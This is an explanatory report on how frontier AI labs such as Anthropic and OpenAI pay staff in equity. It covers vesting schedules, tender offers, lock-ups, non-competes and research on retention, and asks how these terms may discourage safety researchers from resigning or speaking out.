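# Equity pay, vesting and golden handcuffs for safety staff at frontier AI labs

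## How frontier labs pay their staff in equity

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They pay their staff a salary and equity, which is an ownership claim on the company, held as shares, options or units that rise and fall in value with the company. Employees earn the equity over several years, and at both companies it can be worth many times their salary.

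Equity pay poses a particular problem for safety staff, whose main work is alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), safeguards, evaluation or risk policy. A safety researcher may find a fault that ought to delay a product, or may come to believe that the company is acting recklessly and that the public should know. But her wealth depends on the company doing well, and she may lose part of it if she leaves. How much pressure this puts on her depends a good deal on the terms of the equity.

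### Shares, options and profit units

A salary has a known value, and the employee keeps it whatever happens later. Equity changes in value, and it comes with conditions.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met, usually that the employee has worked at the company for a set time. Private companies often add a second condition, that the company is sold or listed on a stock market. The employee pays nothing for the share. A stock option is a right to buy a share at the strike price, which the company fixes on the day of the grant. If the strike price is $10 and the share is later worth $50, the holder can buy at $10 and gain the $40 difference, known as the spread. If the share falls to $8, the holder has no reason to buy at $10, but an RSU would still be worth $8.

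US tax law recognises two sorts of option, incentive stock options (ISOs) and non-qualified stock options (NSOs). SmartAsset, a personal-finance site, explains the federal treatment in a guide for OpenAI staff, and it comes to roughly this:

| Instrument | What the employee pays | When tax falls due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSU | Nothing | On the share's value, as income, when the company delivers it |
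| NSO | The strike price | On the spread, as income, at exercise |
| ISO | The strike price | Usually on sale, though the spread at exercise can trigger the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation with fewer exemptions |

SmartAsset notes that OpenAI's hiring materials mention both RSUs and options but don't describe a standard award for all staff. Before its 2025 restructuring, the company granted profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. PPUs behaved like shares for most purposes. Their price rose with the company's valuation, and staff could sell some when OpenAI arranged a sale.

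Ordinary shares usually carry both voting and economic rights. Anthropic has a separate Class E share for employees that carries votes on certain special matters but no economic rights, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains at thezvi in his reading of the company's prospectus. Staff hold these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

### One grant, from offer letter to cash

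In a hypothetical example, a researcher's offer letter grants her options on 48,000 shares at a strike price of $10, the value of a share that day. When she signs, she has no gain and owes no tax. She can't exercise the options until they vest, which requires her to stay employed. They vest over four years with a one-year cliff, meaning none vest until she has worked there for a year. SmartAsset describes this pattern as common among technology companies, though terms differ between awards.

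Suppose an employee is granted 48,000 options. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets none of them. At twelve months, a quarter of the grant, 12,000 options, vests at once. After that, another 1,000 might vest each month.

By month 30 she has 30,000 vested options and 18,000 unvested ones, and a share is worth $50. She must pay the company $300,000 to turn the vested options into shares. If they are NSOs, the $40 spread on each option counts as income, so she also has $1.2 million of taxable income in a year when she may not have sold any shares. At an assumed combined tax rate of 45%, she owes $540,000 in tax. In total, she needs $840,000 in cash to acquire stock in a private company. With ISOs she would normally owe no regular income tax when she exercises, but she could still owe a large amount under the alternative minimum tax.

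She can't just sell shares to cover this, because a private company's stock has no public market and company rules commonly restrict transfers to outsiders. Staff mostly wait for a tender offer, an organised sale of shares to investors or to the company. The company decides who may take part and how much they may sell. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes one from 2025, in which Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of a person's shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, from current and former staff with at least two years at the company. Even after a stock market listing, staff may have to wait to sell, because a lock-up can temporarily bar existing holders from selling some or all of their stock.

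Suppose she resigns at month 30. Her 18,000 unvested options lapse, and she has a limited time to exercise the 30,000 vested ones. Under US tax law, an ISO loses its favourable treatment if its holder exercises it more than three months after leaving. Many companies set a similar deadline, often 90 days, for all options, though others allow longer. If she can't raise the money to exercise her vested options by the deadline in her agreement, they expire too. A person can therefore lose equity she has fully earned because she lacks cash, without the company making any decision about her.

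Suppose instead that she exercises NSOs when the shares are worth $50, holds them for more than a year and sells at $80. The federal government taxes her capital gain of $30 a share at no more than 20%, leaving aside surcharges and state tax. An ISO holder who waits at least a year after exercise and two years after the grant can have the entire gain above the strike price taxed at that capital gains rate. If the share price has fallen to $8 by the time a sale is possible, the NSO holder has already paid income tax on a $1.2 million gain that no longer exists.

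With an RSU, the researcher doesn't have to buy the share. If delivery also depends on the company going public, the researcher avoids a tax bill on stock they can't sell, because they don't receive the share until the listing. They have to wait for that listing, and they owe income tax on the share's full value when it arrives.

Companies commonly make top-up grants after the first, each with its own vesting schedule, so employees have some unvested equity for as long as they stay. Someone who receives an equal four-year grant every year will, from the third year on, always have at least one and a half grants' worth of unvested equity, even just after a year's vesting and before the next grant. Going public does not normally change this because, as SmartAsset points out, an IPO (initial public offering, the first sale of shares to the public) speeds up vesting only if the terms of the award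 provide for it.

### How much staff hold

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an IPO at $83 a share that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. CNN reported the most widely repeated estimates of employee holdings, which come from Hill, a San Francisco marketplace for private-company shares. Hill estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held equity worth more than $1 million, and that about 600 held more than $100 million.

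Accounts of the CNN report differ on how many employees were above $10 million. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, gives "up to 2,800", as does *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which follows CNN closely. Mint gives approximately 2,800. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* gives "another 2,800" on top of the highest 600, which would make 3,400. The lower total looks right, given how many of the retellings agree on it, and would mean that a little over half the staff had passed $10 million.

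All of these are model estimates of paper value before tax. *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives totals but no individual amounts, and that Reuters could not verify the estimates. The article gives Hill's count of 598 people above $100 million with an expected share price of $70 to $78. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*, gives the same count with the final price of $83, so the count is clearly not precise to the last digit. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports a lower count from CNBC of at least 400.

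Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, made a much lower estimate than Hill, putting the number of current and former Anthropic employees with at least $1 million at about 2,800. (This matches Hill's figure for the $10 million band only by coincidence.) Sacra counted only vested equity, at a valuation of $1.35 trillion. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so a large part of the staff has had little time to vest anything. Hill's 5,100 very probably includes unvested stock, which may explain most of the gap between the two estimates.

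The totals in the prospectus are firmer. Cameron reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average strike price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, that comes to roughly $235 billion, close to the $232 billion that CNBC calculated, or about $44 million per employee. That average is inflated because the total includes unvested awards and perhaps some held by former employees. The filing separates vested from unvested awards only for options, which carried $119 billion of paper gains on 30 September. Of that, $73 billion had vested, so nearly two-fifths of the gain still depended on people staying.

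The value of an employee's equity depends more on start date than on rank. Anthropic options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average strike price of 52 cents. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have, on average, about $66 million of stock once it vests, according to Weinberg's New York Times analysis, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. Support staff also received equity. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites a May 2024 advertisement for an administrative post that offered $140,000 to $190,000 a year and described equity as a major part of the pay.

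OpenAI was still private in November 2026, so less information about its equity pay is public. It reportedly averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a second-hand account on BestHub, a site for software developers. Tech Brew mentions OpenAI job listings with salaries above $500,000. If both figures are about right, the average employee's equity for one year was worth up to three times one of those high salaries. The $1.5 million isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's $44 million average, because it covers one year's pay, while the Anthropic figure is accumulated wealth that includes years of growth in the share price.

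None of these figures separates safety staff from other employees. The estimates group people by the size of their holding or by when they joined, so they don't show whether a lab gives safety researchers more or less equity than engineers, or equity on different terms. A safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023 is likely to be far richer than one who joined in 2026, whatever the company's policy on equity for safety staff.

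### Employers that have no shares to grant

People who do safety work outside the labs mostly work for nonprofits, universities and government institutes, which have no commercial owners and so no shares to give staff. These employers can compete on salary up to a point. The ordinary US federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, which is near the top of the salary range Anthropic advertised for that administrative post, before equity.

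At Weinberg's average multiple, options on $100,000 of stock in 2024 would have become about $6.6 million, or 33 years of pay at $200,000. No plausible rise in nonprofit salaries would close that gap.

Some of this gap is hindsight, though. Anthropic had about $41 million of sales in 2023, and a person who chose it over a university in 2024 accepted options that could well have become worthless. New grants today start from a share price that already reflects the company's success, so another 66-fold rise is hard to imagine, but the stock now has a definite value and is much easier to sell. OpenAI's $1.5 million a year is probably the better guide to what a new recruit gives up by working elsewhere, while the 2024 numbers better indicate what an existing employee would give up by leaving before her grant has vested.

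### Three channels from equity to conduct

Equity can affect what a safety employee does through forfeiture, through company control over vested equity, and through exposure.

Forfeiture is the loss of unvested equity on departure. This is what people usually mean by golden handcuffs, since the prospect of losing pay discourages employees from leaving. The researcher who resigns at month 30 in the example above gives up options with a paper gain of $720,000. Forfeiture should therefore make people more likely to stay, and those who do leave more likely to go just after a vesting date. It should also make employees somewhat cautious inside the company, because someone dismissed for making trouble typically loses her unvested equity too. But it doesn't deter her from speaking out after she leaves, because she has already lost that equity.

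Antena 3 reports that Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff were deterred because they knew what leaving would cost them. Benson, who runs a marketplace for shares in such companies, gave no departure figures to support his opinion. People also stay at a fast-growing company because they believe in it or find the work interesting, so low turnover alone doesn't show that equity is keeping them there.

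Company control over vested equity is the company's power to cancel a leaver's earned equity or bar its sale. This power should make people less willing to criticise the company after they leave. A former employee who holds $5 million in private stock and needs the company's permission to sell any of it has a reason to stay quiet if she thinks the company might use this power, even if nobody has threatened her. The effect depends on the company keeping control over the shares, so it should weaken a great deal once a leaver holds unrestricted listed stock in her own brokerage account.

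Exposure is the degree to which a person's wealth rises and falls with the company's value, whether or not she still works there. It is expected to affect her judgement even without a threat or a vesting date. An employee whose fortune depends on a product launch may sincerely find the evidence of danger less convincing than an outsider would, and never feel that she is holding anything back. Based on the share counts in the prospectus, the average Anthropic employee gained nearly $8 million on paper between the IPO price of $83 and the first day's close of $97.17, then lost about $5 million of it over the next few days as the price slipped to around $88.

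Anthropic seems to have tried to screen out candidates motivated mainly by money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company was asking candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly worried about AI workers putting money before mission. The question is a weak filter because candidates can give the answer they think the company wants.

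An employee who resigns has no more unvested equity to forfeit, but is still exposed to the company's value through the stock they keep. Selling stock reduces that exposure but doesn't affect grants that have yet to vest. Money an employee has already taken out counteracts all three channels. Someone with a few million dollars in an index fund can afford to resign, hire a lawyer and go without a salary for years, which a junior researcher at a university usually can't. Large equity awards could therefore, in principle, make safety staff bolder or more cautious, depending on how much of the stock has vested and how much they have been able to sell.

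## What a resignation forfeits under a vesting schedule

When a safety researcher resigns, her loss depends on how much of her equity has yet to vest, what it's worth that day and how much of it her next employer will replace. All of these can change a great deal within a year, so two colleagues with similar jobs may lose very different amounts by resigning.

### The cost of leaving in a given month

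The cost of leaving after t months is

C(t) = U(t) × P(t) × d − R

U(t) is the number of units still unvested at time t, and P(t) is the value of one unit at that time (for an option, the share price minus the strike price). d is the discount for risk, a number between 0 and 1. R is what a new employer pays to replace the lost units.

For a grant of N units that vests evenly over 48 months, the number of unvested units after t months, U(t), is N until the cliff and N × (1 − t/48) after it.

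A dollar of unvested stock is worth less to an employee than a dollar of salary, because the price may fall, the company may dismiss her before the stock vests, and she may already have most of her savings in the company. A researcher who expects an accident or a government ban to wreck the company's value should value unvested stock less than a colleague who expects neither, so the same grant should give her somewhat less reason to stay.

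This illustrative example ignores tax and dilution (the issue of new shares, which shrinks each existing share's portion of the company), and sets d to 1 and R to 0. In March 2025 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion, as The Decoder reported. Suppose a researcher joined that month with a grant worth $1 million. Twenty months later Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, or 24.4 times as much, so the whole grant is worth about $24.4 million. She still has 28 of her 48 months to serve, so resigning would forfeit 28/48 of the grant, or about $14.2 million. About $0.5 million more vests each month she stays.

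| Months served | Forfeited at the March 2025 price | Forfeited at the listing price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $0.58 million | $14.2 million |
| 24 | $0.50 million | $12.2 million |
| 36 | $0.25 million | $6.1 million |
| 47 | $0.02 million | $0.5 million |

A company that raises money usually issues new shares, so its share price will have risen by less than its valuation, and the true figures are lower. The $14.2 million can also overstate what she forfeits by resigning now, because she would have to work 28 more months to collect it. If she intends to leave within a year anyway, she is choosing between resigning now and resigning next November, a difference of about $6.1 million.

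### Why growth tightens the handcuffs

If the share price never moves, a resignation forfeits less with every month after the cliff. The researcher would have forfeited $1 million by leaving on her first day and $583,000 by leaving after 20 months. In the example, the share price has risen so much that she would forfeit $14.2 million after 20 months, although she has already earned two-fifths of the grant.

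The amount an employee would forfeit by resigning falls as shares vest and rises with the share price. With n months of vesting left, the forfeiture grows over the next month if the price rises by more than 1/(n − 1). For a new four-year grant, that threshold is about 2.1% a month, or 29% a year. Anthropic's valuation grew by an average of about 17% a month between March 2025 and the listing. At that pace, the forfeiture would keep growing until month 42, six months before the grant had fully vested.

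People who joined in 2024 and 2025 probably have the most to lose by resigning. A researcher who joined in 2022 has seen enormous growth but has vested nearly all of her first grant, while the price has hardly moved for someone who joined in late 2026 and has almost everything left to vest. Anthropic options granted in 2024 rose 66-fold on Weinberg's average, so a person who joined in the middle of that year with options on $1 million of stock would still have about $27 million unvested at the listing.

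Economists see this as one of the attractions of equity for employers. *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a literature review for the Swedish Agency for Growth Policy Analysis, summarises a 2004 argument by the economist Paul Oyer. When an industry booms, rivals offer its workers higher pay, but the value of the workers' unvested stock rises too, so the company can keep them without renegotiating salaries. In a slump, both outside offers and the value of the stock fall.

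Oyer's argument relies on outside offers moving with the share price. This is roughly true of offers from rival labs, but not of salaries at universities and government institutes. An AI boom therefore raises the value of the unvested equity that a researcher would forfeit by moving to one of those institutions, without raising the salary they would earn there.

### What a new employer pays back

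A rival lab can cover the full cost of leaving. If OpenAI wanted to hire the researcher in the example, it could add $14 million of its own stock to the grant it would have offered anyway. She would probably have to discount this stock too, since replacement stock commonly comes with a new vesting schedule, and she would forfeit any unvested shares if she left OpenAI.

Some offers have been far larger than that. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, reports that Meta offered some leading AI researchers and executives hundreds of millions of dollars each, and a few up to $1 billion. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. In August 2025 OpenAI responded with one-time bonuses for some of its top researchers and engineers, some worth millions of dollars (HR Grapevine, 2025). The only Meta recruit Jacobs names, Shengjia Zhao, helped create ChatGPT. A rival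 might pay less for a researcher who specialises in identifying reasons to delay a launch, though labs also compete for safety staff.

Employers have sometimes tried to prevent these offers. Google, Apple and other Silicon Valley companies illegally agreed not to hire each other's workers, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2015 (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018, *The Option to Quit*).

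A nonprofit or a government institute has no stock to offer, so R is close to zero. For each month she stays at Anthropic, the researcher in the example vests as much as a $200,000 job would pay her in two and a half years. Leaving for a competitor might cost her nothing, or even make her richer, while leaving the industry would cost her millions. Vesting therefore most discourages leaving the industry, which safety researchers may have particular reason to do. A researcher who thinks her own lab is reckless may well think the same of its rivals, and may want to work somewhere that can check on all of them.

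Fortune (2026) reports figures from Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, over 12 months. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so three in five joined one of these three competitors. One would expect this if buyouts make such moves cheap, but researchers also move for computing power and interesting colleagues, and the figures don't separate safety staff from everyone else.

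Zeki also counted hires for each departure in these roles. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3, while DeepMind's ratio has fallen from roughly 12 to about 2. Low attrition at Anthropic is plausible, but this ratio alone can't establish it, because hiring also pushes the ratio up. A company of 1,000 that hires 2,000 people in a year and loses 90 has a ratio of 22 to 1, with departures equal to 9% of its original staff.

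### Shorter cliffs

A new employee who resigns or is dismissed in the last weeks before a one-year cliff forfeits all the equity that would have vested at the cliff, so she has a financial reason to stay and to avoid annoying a manager who could dismiss her.

Several labs have shortened their cliffs. OpenAI cut its cliff, or initial waiting period, from twelve months to six in April 2025, then told staff in December that it was abolishing it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The headline is a little misleading, because OpenAI dropped only the cliff, and the report doesn't suggest that new staff get their whole grant on arrival. xAI shortened its cliff in the summer of 2025, though by how much is unclear. Anthropic has a six-month cliff, according to a researcher who left in 2026.

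Companies seem to be dropping the first-year cliff mainly to compete for recruits. Zaheer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi, told the press that they needed to be more competitive, HR Grapevine reports. OpenAI, however, told staff that it wanted new employees to take risks without worrying that they might lose their jobs before receiving any equity, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025).

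OpenAI presumably made the change to encourage bold product ideas, but it also protects a safety researcher who objects to a launch in her third month. Under the old rule, she would have left with no equity if OpenAI dismissed her for objecting. Now she should keep what she has earned so far, perhaps $375,000 at the company's reported average of $1.5 million a year. The change makes no difference to her after the first year, even though most of her grant is still unvested then.

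### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic before any of his stock there had vested. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he announced his resignation in posts on X, which accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026), Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any stock vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

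The value of Coxon's grant isn't public. On the usual four-year schedule, he would have secured six months' worth, or an eighth of the grant, if he had stayed another two months. The other seven-eighths would have taken about three and a half more years to earn, so most of what he gave up was pay for future work. He had joined only around May, so the share price had little time to rise before he left. The researcher in the worked example would forfeit 14 times the original value of her whole grant, while Coxon's loss was probably much closer to the original value of his.

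He also still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He had spent three years on research at the two companies, presumably most of it at OpenAI, so he had probably vested a good deal there. That equity might have made it easier to leave Anthropic. He still gains if OpenAI's value rises, so he was speaking against his own interest when he criticised OpenAI as well.

Coxon wasn't on the safety staff. Mint describes his work at both companies as research on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Pretraining researchers are among the people rival labs most want to hire, so he could probably have had a buyout if he had wanted one.

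His case shows that forfeiture doesn't stop everyone from resigning, but we can't infer from it how many people forfeiture does stop, because those who decide to wait for a vesting date rarely say so. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. If that guess is right, it fits the idea that people with concerns tend to wait until they have less to lose, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people usually need a few years inside a company to become disillusioned with it.

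### Non-competes and paid notice at Google DeepMind

DeepMind has also used non-compete clauses, which bar leavers from working for competitors for a set period, to slow departures. Two former employees told Business Insider that six-month clauses were common and that senior researchers had one-year clauses, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google described its terms as standard market practice. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* reports that the company also used long notice periods.

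Google pays people during their noncompete period, an arrangement known as garden leave, so they mainly lose time. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former employee who asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" The complaint became public when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice president at Microsoft AI, wrote on X that staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape these contracts. He had an interest in the issue because Microsoft competes with Google for researchers, but the former employees' accounts of the contract terms support his.

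In the formula, a non-compete lowers R because a rival will pay less for someone who can't start until next year. It should therefore discourage moves to competitors more than moves to nonprofits, while unvested equity does the opposite. A non-compete may not apply at all to a safety researcher who leaves DeepMind for a university.

Garden leave could still affect her. TechRepublic reports that people on it can't take other jobs, and someone serving out notice generally remains an employee with duties to her employer. A researcher who resigns in protest might have to wait months before she can join an outside evaluator or speak as freely as a former employee.

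Companies seem to treat legal restraints and equity as substitutes. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (Erik Lie and Tingting Que, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) describes a test of this using US companies between 1992 and 2005. Courts in some states adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine in those years, which lets a company stop a former employee from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably expose trade secrets. After a state's courts adopted it, companies there granted fewer options to both executives and ordinary staff. The drop was larger at companies with heavy research spending, which have more know-how to lose. When Florida, Michigan and Texas later rejected the doctrine, grants to both groups rose again.

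The reversal makes coincidence unlikely. The result also suggests why equity matters so much at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are headquartered in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce non-competes against employees, so equity is one of the few strong ways they have to retain staff.

### Whether equity prevents departures or delays them

Employers' behaviour suggests that they expect unvested equity to keep people from leaving. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, working paper 2004, journal article 2005) examined three possible reasons for granting options widely. Options might make people work harder, attract people who believe in the company, or discourage them from leaving. Using a 2000 survey of companies with broad option plans, Oyer and Schaefer calculated what would have to be true for each reason to justify the options that middle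 managers received.

The first reason, incentives, mostly failed to explain the options. At many companies, the extra pay managers would need for bearing the risk of holding options was vastly larger than the pay they would need for the added effort. Options made sense as an incentive only where a manager could do things of great value to the company with little effort, and the company could hardly tell whether she was doing them. Retention made sense if market salaries for these managers moved by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years, which is easy to believe. So did attracting believers, since a somewhat cautious employee who expected the stock to rise by about 25% a year would prefer salary plus options to a cash package that cost the company the same.

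Oyer and Schaefer explained why companies grant options but didn't measure whether employees stayed. Their result about employees who believe in their company supports the view that some lab staff would stay without golden handcuffs.

Aldatmaz and colleagues measured this by following employment at individual workplaces after companies made large option grants to ordinary staff. Over the next three years, while the options were vesting, turnover fell by about 2% of employment a year. If a fifth of staff normally leave each year and half of them hold options, the annual rate of leaving among option holders drops from 20% to 16%. Turnover fell only when the stock market had done well since the grant. This is good evidence that the options caused the fall, because unvested options have little value after a bad market and shouldn't keep anyone from leaving.

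But in the fourth year, once the options had probably vested, turnover rose and cancelled 87% of the earlier reduction. Aldatmaz and colleagues conclude that such plans "delay, instead of prevent, turnover".

*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) measures this delay using individual employee records and vesting dates that fell more or less at random. Option holders' quitting rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after a vesting date, and the options delayed departures by three to five months. The increase was limited to voluntary departures and was larger when the options were worth more. Employees have the most reason to wait when a large block vests at once, so departures should cluster less at a lab that vests a small amount every month, except around a cliff.

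The largest effects are among executives. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied the sudden removal of vesting conditions. A US accounting rule adopted in December 2004 required companies to count stock options as an expense, including options already granted but not yet vested. To avoid the charge on those unvested options, 723 companies vested them immediately. A departing chief executive could then keep about $0.8 million more in options, roughly a year's equity pay.

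These companies had chosen to act, and those with restless executives may have been more likely to do so. Jochem and colleagues addressed this by using the deadline, which depended on the month a company's financial year ended. Companies had set that month long before, for unrelated reasons. Departures rose first at companies with the earlier deadline and a year later at the others. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early raised the rate of voluntary departure among chief executives from 5% to 21.2%, and turnover among a wider group of top executives from 8.8% to 21.3%.

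This is the best evidence that forfeiture keeps people from leaving. Earlier studies had found no link between unvested equity and executive turnover, perhaps because boards grant more of it when they fear an executive will leave. Still, the result doesn't settle whether equity prevents departures. In a 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues reported that turnover at the first group of companies fell again a year later. A backlog of executives who had been waiting to leave and went as soon as they could would produce that pattern.

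For a single grant, the evidence suggests that vesting delays resignations. Labs can extend the delay with top-up grants, and Aldatmaz and colleagues acknowledge that repeat grants complicate their estimate.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to frontier labs, where the grants are much larger. In the US government survey that Oyer and Schaefer used, workplaces that granted options in 1999 gave an average of $3,331 per employee. OpenAI's reported average is about 450 times that, without adjusting for inflation. Larger grants should give people more reason to stay until the grants vest, but they also leave people rich enough to do something else afterwards. A 2017 U.S. Census Bureau working paper, *Going Entrepreneurial?*, found that stock market listings led more employees to leave for start-ups but did not change how many moved to established companies. The paper attributes this to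 new wealth, which makes a risky job easier to accept. New wealth may also make it easier to accept a poorly paid job at a safety nonprofit.

If AI develops quickly, delaying a resignation may matter nearly as much as preventing it. Coxon wrote that people at the labs think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are right, a grant that postpones a researcher's resignation from 2026 to 2029 keeps her at the lab for most of the years when leaving might have made a difference. But if she does good safety work in those three years, that work could be worth more than a public resignation.

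## How shares become cash, and who controls the timing

A researcher owns her shares once they vest, but at a private company she can rarely sell them until the company arranges a sale. The company therefore partly decides when she'll have enough cash to leave comfortably. A stock market listing takes away most of that control, though this can take a year.

### How a tender offer works

A private company doesn't normally have to hold a tender offer. If it decides to, it picks the date and either finds outside investors to buy the shares or buys them back with its own cash. The company and any outside buyers agree on a price, usually based on the latest funding round. Staff can only decide whether to sell at that price.

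The company also decides who may take part in a sale. It can require people to have worked there, or held their shares, for a minimum time, and it can include or exclude former employees. OpenAI's terms let it exclude them until it changed its policy in 2024. The company then caps how much each person may sell, as a fraction of their shares, a dollar amount, or both. Eligible holders typically have a few weeks to decide. After that, any shares they keep are as hard to sell as before.

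The cap can matter a lot to someone who wants to resign. The researcher in the first worked example had 30,000 vested options at month 30, with a strike price of $10, a share price of $50 and a tax rate of 45%. Suppose a tender offer lets her sell a fifth of those options before she leaves. She makes $22 after tax on each option she exercises and sells, or $132,000 in total. Exercising the other 24,000 and keeping the shares costs $28 each, including tax, or $672,000, so she is $540,000 short. She would have to sell about 56% of her vested options to pay for keeping the rest.

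### OpenAI's share sales

In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, and for many of them this was the first chance to sell since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

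About 75 people each sold the full $30 million. Together they took $2.25 billion, a third of the money, while the others averaged roughly $8 million each. Even $8 million would support most people for life, so OpenAI now has several hundred current and former staff who don't need another pay cheque. Their wealth may still depend on OpenAI's share price, though. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion, so selling $30 million would reduce his stake by a thousandth.

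In August 2026 OpenAI completed another sale, of about $7 billion, again open to current and former staff. 李's *IPO前再套现*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the valuation as $852 billion. In June, Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) had put the valuation for the planned sale at $730 billion. Both figures imply the same share price, because they are OpenAI's March valuation with and without the $122 billion it raised in that round. Wilson also cites a count by The Information, a technology news site, of at least eight OpenAI sales over five years, worth more than $9 billion to employees. The August sale brings the total to around $16 billion.

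Staff who want to sell more will probably have to wait for OpenAI to arrange it. The company announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted draft listing documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a listing in 2026, SmartAsset reports, and the company was reportedly seeking private money at a $1.4 trillion valuation instead. Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed the listing to 2027, citing growing doubts about the safety of AI models as one reason. The delay may well be good for safety, but a safety researcher who leaves OpenAI with vested stock will depend on the company's goodwill for longer.

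### Anthropic's sales before its listing

Anthropic's first buyback, in May 2025, was much smaller. Each person could sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, so the dollar limit affected only people with more than $10 million of stock. The Decoder put the total at several hundred million dollars, with shares priced at the March valuation of $61.5 billion.

According to Wilson, the company arranged a second sale in early 2026, after a funding round that valued it at $350 billion. The sale's size and limits aren't public. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) relays The Information's finding that Anthropic's buybacks and staff sales had totaled billions of dollars, less than OpenAI's.

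Someone who sold $2 million of stock in May 2025 gave up shares that would have been worth up to $49 million at the listing 18 months later (somewhat less after dilution). Selling may still have been sensible, since nobody could count on such growth and $2 million is enough to live on for years. But colleagues who saw this may have learned to hold on to their shares, which keeps them heavily exposed to the company's share price even when it lets them sell.

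### The lock-up after Anthropic's listing

Existing holders supplied 23,648,646 of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's IPO, according to Anthropic (2026). Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report citing TechCrunch's calculations, says each of the seven co-founders planned to sell slightly more than 3.3 million. The total divides exactly by seven, so the co-founders were very probably the only existing holders who sold. At $83 a share, each received about $280 million before fees. Other staff had to wait until trading began, and the lock-up then limited what they could sell.

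A traditional lock-up lasts about 180 days, according to an SEC description that SmartAsset cites. Anthropic instead releases shares in stages over roughly a year, much as SpaceX did after its June listing. The table combines the schedule that Financial Express copied from the prospectus with the later share counts and dates in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Release date | Most shares released | Main holders, where reported |
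| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Current and former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February | 1.3 billion in all | Other holders, including smaller investors |
| Second trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | Includes staff |
| Five dates over the next ten weeks | 2.4 billion in all | |
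| After first-quarter 2027 results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | 3 billion | Includes up to 29% of the founders' shares |
| Four dates over the next eleven weeks | 1.8 billion in all | |
| After second-quarter results, then five more dates | 3.1 billion in all | |
| After third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | 1.9 billion | Includes the rest of the founders' shares |

These amounts add up to about 15.5 billion shares, which matches MarketWatch's total for all the stock under lock-up, so the schedule looks complete. The total includes shares the company has not yet issued under options and RSUs.

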